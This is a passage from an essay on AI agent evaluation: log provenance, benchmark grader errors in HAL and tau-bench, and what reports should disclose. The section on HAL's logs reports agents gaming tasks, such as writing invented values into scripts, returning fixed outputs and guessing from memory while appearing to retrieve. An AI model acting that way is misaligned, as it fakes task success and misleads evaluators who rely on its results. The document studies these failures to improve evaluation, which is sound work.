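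If B passes 18 tasks only with the full cache and 10 only with the empty one, and its changes are unrelated to A's, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 16 points. The evidence that the cache favours A is therefore borderline, although the cache clearly affects A's own score. If both models tend to fail on the same tasks when the cache is empty, the interval will be narrower.

Showing that the *order* changes takes even more evidence, because the tester has to show that A is really ahead under one condition and B under the other. A 4-point lead is eight tasks. If the two models disagree on 40 tasks, split 24 to 16, McNemar's statistic is 1.6, so neither lead would be reliable. The reversal between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet on Gaia2's timed tasks was much clearer.

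Ten models form 45 pairs, so about two pairs would appear to show a difference at the 5% level even if the condition favoured no model. The tester should either choose the important pairs in advance or require stronger evidence for each pair. Kotawala's analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard suggests that many apparent reversals would be noise. Of 40 pairs of models ranked there, 11 were too close for the benchmark to separate reliably even under a single condition.

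*LiveBrowseComp* allows a rough comparison of whole rankings. Its questions depend on facts from the 90 days before it was built, which the models are unlikely to remember. The BrowseComp scores of 11 models had a rank correlation of 0.87 with their scores on a Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, and 0.74 with their scores on LiveBrowseComp, where 1 would mean an identical order. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from last place on BrowseComp to sixth on LiveBrowseComp. This fits the idea that models that remember more score higher on the older benchmark, especially since human searchers solved about 30% of the questions on both. But the two benchmarks use different questions, and with only 11 models the gap between 0.87 and 0.74 could easily be chance.

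Repeated runs with the same full cache show how often two models swap ranks. If they swap often, a swap after emptying the cache is no evidence that the cache favoured either of them.

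## What run logs can show and what a report should disclose

Rerunning a benchmark under a changed condition takes about as many resources as the first run. Reading the log of the original run usually takes far fewer, and it can show which reruns are worth doing. For example, if no response in the log came from a cache, the tester can skip the cache experiment. The log can show this only if the harness recorded where each response came from.

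### What a log has to record

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into three parts: what the agent received before it started, the steps it took, and its final answer with the grading. They want the log to include the grader's input, marking rules and decision, because graders make mistakes too. To reveal an environmental shortcut, a log also needs details that the agent itself may never see:

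- a *provenance tag* on every response, which labels it as a live call, cache, simulator or fallback;
- the age of the response, and the maximum age that the test allows;
- how long the agent waited, and how often the harness retried the call;
- the route that failed, if the harness or the agent took a fallback;
- the model that actually answered;
- the reason the run ended.

*SAP* (2026) uses similar tags in data for training agents. It labels each argument of a tool call with its source, such as the user's message or the output of an earlier call. If that source is unusable and the software takes the value from somewhere else, a field called "fallback_from" records the original source. An evaluation log could do the same for responses. The entry "cache, fallback from live call" would show that the live call failed, which "cache" alone would not.

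Tags are most useful when the categories are narrow. Firefly (Lu et al.), the benchmark with a cache-based simulator described earlier, separates two kinds of replay. In 33.1% of calls, the request matched a saved one exactly. In another 18.4%, a language model judged, possibly wrongly, that the request meant the same as a saved one. Together they make up about half of all calls, but 78.9% of the calls that did not return an error. A report that gives a cache share should therefore state which calls the percentage is based on.

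Run logs need to include the full response because a status code doesn't always show whether a call succeeded. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) points out that a service may return the success code, "200 OK", with a message that it is under maintenance. A log that keeps only the codes would count this outage as a successful call.

The model's name can mislead in the same way. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Together AI began serving a newer version of DeepSeek R1 under the old name on the day of its release. A log of only the requested name would not have shown the change. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) describes a record of each run that includes the configuration requested, the configuration used and how the run ended, so that a reader can tell a scientific failure from an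 infrastructure failure. Kapoor and colleagues had trouble telling such failures apart, because some agents that hit a rate limit stopped without reporting it, and the evaluation software marked their answers wrong.

### A correct answer from an expired cache entry

In the cheapest-flight example, suppose the harness may use saved fares that are up to 24 hours old if the flight service doesn't reply. The log of one run (invented for this example) might look like this:

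| Time | Event | Source | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Request for fares | model | Boston to Lisbon, 12 March |
| 10:00:30 | No reply | live call | timeout after 30 seconds |
| 10:01:00 | No reply | live call, first retry | timeout after 30 seconds |
| 10:01:01 | List of fares | cache, fallback from live call | 9 days old, maximum 24 hours; cheapest fare $412 |
| 10:01:06 | Answer: $412 | model | same model as requested |
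| 10:01:06 | End of run | harness | agent gave a final answer |
| 10:05:00 | Pass | grader | live fare at 10:05 was $412 |

The agent gave the correct fare without receiving a current price. Its answer passed the grader's check against the live fare because the fare happened to be the same as nine days earlier.

A reader can spot this in the fourth row, where the source is the cache and the age is far above the maximum. The harness used the cache because the two attempts in the preceding rows had failed. Without the last two columns, the reader would see a request, two failed attempts, a list of fares and a correct answer, and could easily assume that a third attempt had reached the live service.

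Searching thousands of logs for such cases requires a precise question, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes defining the purpose its first step. Here the question might be which passes depended on a response older than the maximum. An agent that received the old fares might not have depended on them, because it could have found the price again on a live site. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents base their actions on, therefore recommends that logs connect each tool's output to the later steps that used it. In the invented log, the $412 can only have come from the cache.

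### How the Holistic Agent Leaderboard read its logs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs many models and benchmarks through shared evaluation software and publishes the logs. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, too many to read by hand, so the team used Docent, a tool that uses a language model (here GPT-5) to search logs for behaviour described in a written rubric. They searched 2,184 runs, about a tenth of the total, from four of the benchmarks.

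In eight cases on AssistantBench, which asks agents to find information on the web, an agent came across the correct answer in the benchmark's published dataset or in a research paper. The agents didn't always use it. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer on Hugging Face and carried on without it, and in another, GPT-4.1 tried to solve the task itself. Other agents guessed, such as o4-mini, which answered from "external knowledge" without retrieving anything after a review website blocked it. A timeout can cause the same fallback to memory.

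CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce a research paper's results by running its code, but o4-mini looked up an axis label in the code instead of running it, and DeepSeek V3 responded to errors by writing invented values into the script. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, some agents returned fixed values instead of calculating them. Kapoor and colleagues mostly give examples of shortcuts rather than rates, so their analysis doesn't show how much these shortcuts raised scores.

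Reading the logs also revealed a more serious problem in a harness for τ-bench's airline tasks. The harness, which came with the benchmark, showed the model worked examples before each task, and some of these were taken from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this harness, and they excluded all the results.

Researchers checked some of the runs GPT-5 had flagged to see how reliable its flags were. Under rubrics about following instructions, the flag was correct in 87% of 49 runs on AssistantBench and 94% of 36 on τ-bench. Under a rubric about whether agents verified their results, it was correct in all 31 runs checked on CORE-Bench. These are good results, but none of the three rubrics was the one for shortcuts. The checks also don't show how many cases GPT-5 missed, which is harder to measure because someone has to read long logs in which it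 flagged nothing. If it flags 20 runs and 18 contain real shortcuts, then at least 18 runs contain shortcuts, but the total could be much higher.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend having people check both flagged and unflagged runs, drawn from runs that were not used to write the rubric. Including unflagged runs would also give an estimate of how many cases the flag misses.

The wording of a rubric can also produce a misleading result. On AssistantBench, Docent flagged an "environmental barrier", such as a browser crash, in 56.4% of failed runs and 2.3% of successful ones. But the rubric counted a barrier only if the run ended without a final answer, and a run without an answer can hardly succeed. The difference is therefore weak evidence of how often agents overcome such barriers.

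Logs can also show that agents are failing tasks because the tasks themselves are flawed. Kirgis and colleagues studied runs by 13 models on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger models failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether the failed answers should have passed, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 tasks.

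Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is about 10.4 of 50 tasks before the removal and 10 of 25 after it, so the agents almost never passed a faulty task five times in a row.

### Runs that the grader never scored

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited HAL's published logs and found a different reason for low scores. HAL had tested nine models on the airline tasks in two harnesses: Tool-Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and Generalist, which HAL uses for several benchmarks. On the 41 tasks whose correct solution reads or changes the database, scores were 13 points lower with Generalist. A reader could easily have concluded that a general-purpose harness performs much worse than a specialized one.

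The τ-bench grader scores a run only if the agent calls a tool that ends the conversation, such as a transfer to a human, or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist agent often sent the customer a closing message and exited before any reply, so the grader never ran and the software stored a score of zero. The grader ran on 98% of the Tool-Calling runs but only 51% of the Generalist runs.

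Liu graded the remaining runs from the logs, using the benchmark's own rule and without rerunning any agents. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which closed the average gap between the harnesses. Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, compared with eight before, but most of the gaps had shrunk to a few points.

The correction makes the comparison fairer, but most of the gain comes from tasks whose correct solution only reads the database. Even the do-nothing agent described earlier might pass these tasks, so this part of the gain is weak evidence of skill. On tasks that require changing the database, accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33, but this gain is stronger evidence because the agent made the required change itself in all 23 newly passed runs.

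### Actions that the agent never took

The logs also attributed τ-bench's own actions to the agent. To check a run, τ-bench resets the database, carries out the correct solution and compares the resulting database with the one the agent left. It carries out the solution with the same function that carries out the agent's actions, and this function adds every action to a single list. HAL stored that whole list as the agent's actions.

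Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, but the record contained the complete correct solution. Someone studying those records would think the agent had solved the task and might blame the grader for marking it as failed.

Removing the grader's actions afterwards is hard. They usually come at the end of the record, and Liu's first audit relied on that to find them. It missed 73 Generalist runs in which the harness had added its closing message after the grader's actions, and Liu later published a correction. If the software had tagged each action as the agent's, the simulated customer's or the grader's, auditors would not have had to guess its source from its position.

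HAL's software also counted the same model calls twice in 70 of 134 runs and reported exactly double the true cost. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99, and both are believable prices for 50 tasks.

Liu reported the three HAL problems to the maintainers on 3 September 2026 and says they responded well. On 7 October a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three. The leaderboard now has notices, dated 5 October, saying that some costs are too high, that the Generalist scores are a lower bound, and that users should remove the grader's actions from the records. But by 3 November the maintainers had not changed the scores, costs or archived logs, so people who downloaded the logs earlier may never see the warnings. Liu had also reported problems to the maintainers of τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench, and had received no reply by that date.

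τ²-bench scores can depend on the version of the grader. The benchmark has a command that regrades saved runs with newer software. For four files of telecom tasks, the command failed to recognise the type of agent and rebuilt the environment without the simulated customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command still printed them as normal results. A correct update can also change a ranking. An announced fix to the grading of banking tasks moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

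Liu's evidence comes from only two leaderboards, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. But both have careful maintainers, and Liu could find the errors only because they publish their logs.

### What a log can't settle

A log can show that an agent took a shortcut, but not whether it would have succeeded without one. In the flight example, the log records only what happened with the cache in place.

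Kapoor and colleagues mention the same limit in their analysis of failures. The analysis shows where an agent went wrong, but the agent might have made another mistake even if that one had been corrected. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and environment at each failure, correct the error and continue from there, which they couldn't afford.

Statistics from many logs don't remove the problem. In HAL, the odds of success were 1.87 times as high when an agent verified its results, after adjusting for the model, task and several other factors. Verification may well help, but agents may also be more likely to verify when they already have a promising result. Kirgis and colleagues advise against making causal claims without an experiment, such as the controlled reruns described in the previous section.

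A log can still be used to estimate the range of possible inflation. Suppose an agent passes 124 of 200 tasks, a score of 62%, and the log shows that 18 of those passes depended on expired cache entries. With live data, the score would have been 53% if all 18 had failed and 62% if all had passed. The expired entries therefore added between 0 and 9 percentage points, provided that the log captures every such case and no failed run would have passed with live data.

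The tester can narrow this range by rerunning just the 18 tasks, each with and without the expired entry, since results also vary between identical runs.

### What a report should disclose

Most readers won't have time to examine logs, and some evaluators can't publish them because the logs contain private data, trade secrets or answers that future models could learn. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details or giving access only to independent evaluators. In either case, an evaluator can count the important events and publish the totals with the score.

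In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score, and most dropped such runs without showing a count. They also showed that the same results on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning work, gave a score of 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. They propose publishing a "drops manifest" with each score, which lists the data that the score used and the data that it left out.

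The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers benchmark design, but many of the errors in this section arose when someone ran the benchmark or graded or stored the results. The list below covers test conditions and how the runs were handled, and pairs each item with an error it would expose.

| What to disclose | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Share of tasks that used saved or simulated responses, and the age of the saved ones | A pass that relied on a nine-day-old fare |
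| Date of any snapshot, and how the builders chose its pages | An answer that was correct only when someone saved the page, or a search made easy by a small collection |
| Share of tasks that used each fallback, with separate pass rates | Passes from memory or from a substitute model, credited to the tool or model under test |
| Limits on time, steps and memory, and the share of runs that reached them | A ranking that holds only under one time limit |
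| Number of discarded runs, with reasons | A score that rose because the evaluator left out crashes the agent had caused |
| Share of runs that the grader scored | Zeros for runs that nobody graded, as with HAL's Generalist |
| Version of the grader and of the task data | A change in rank that came from new grading software |
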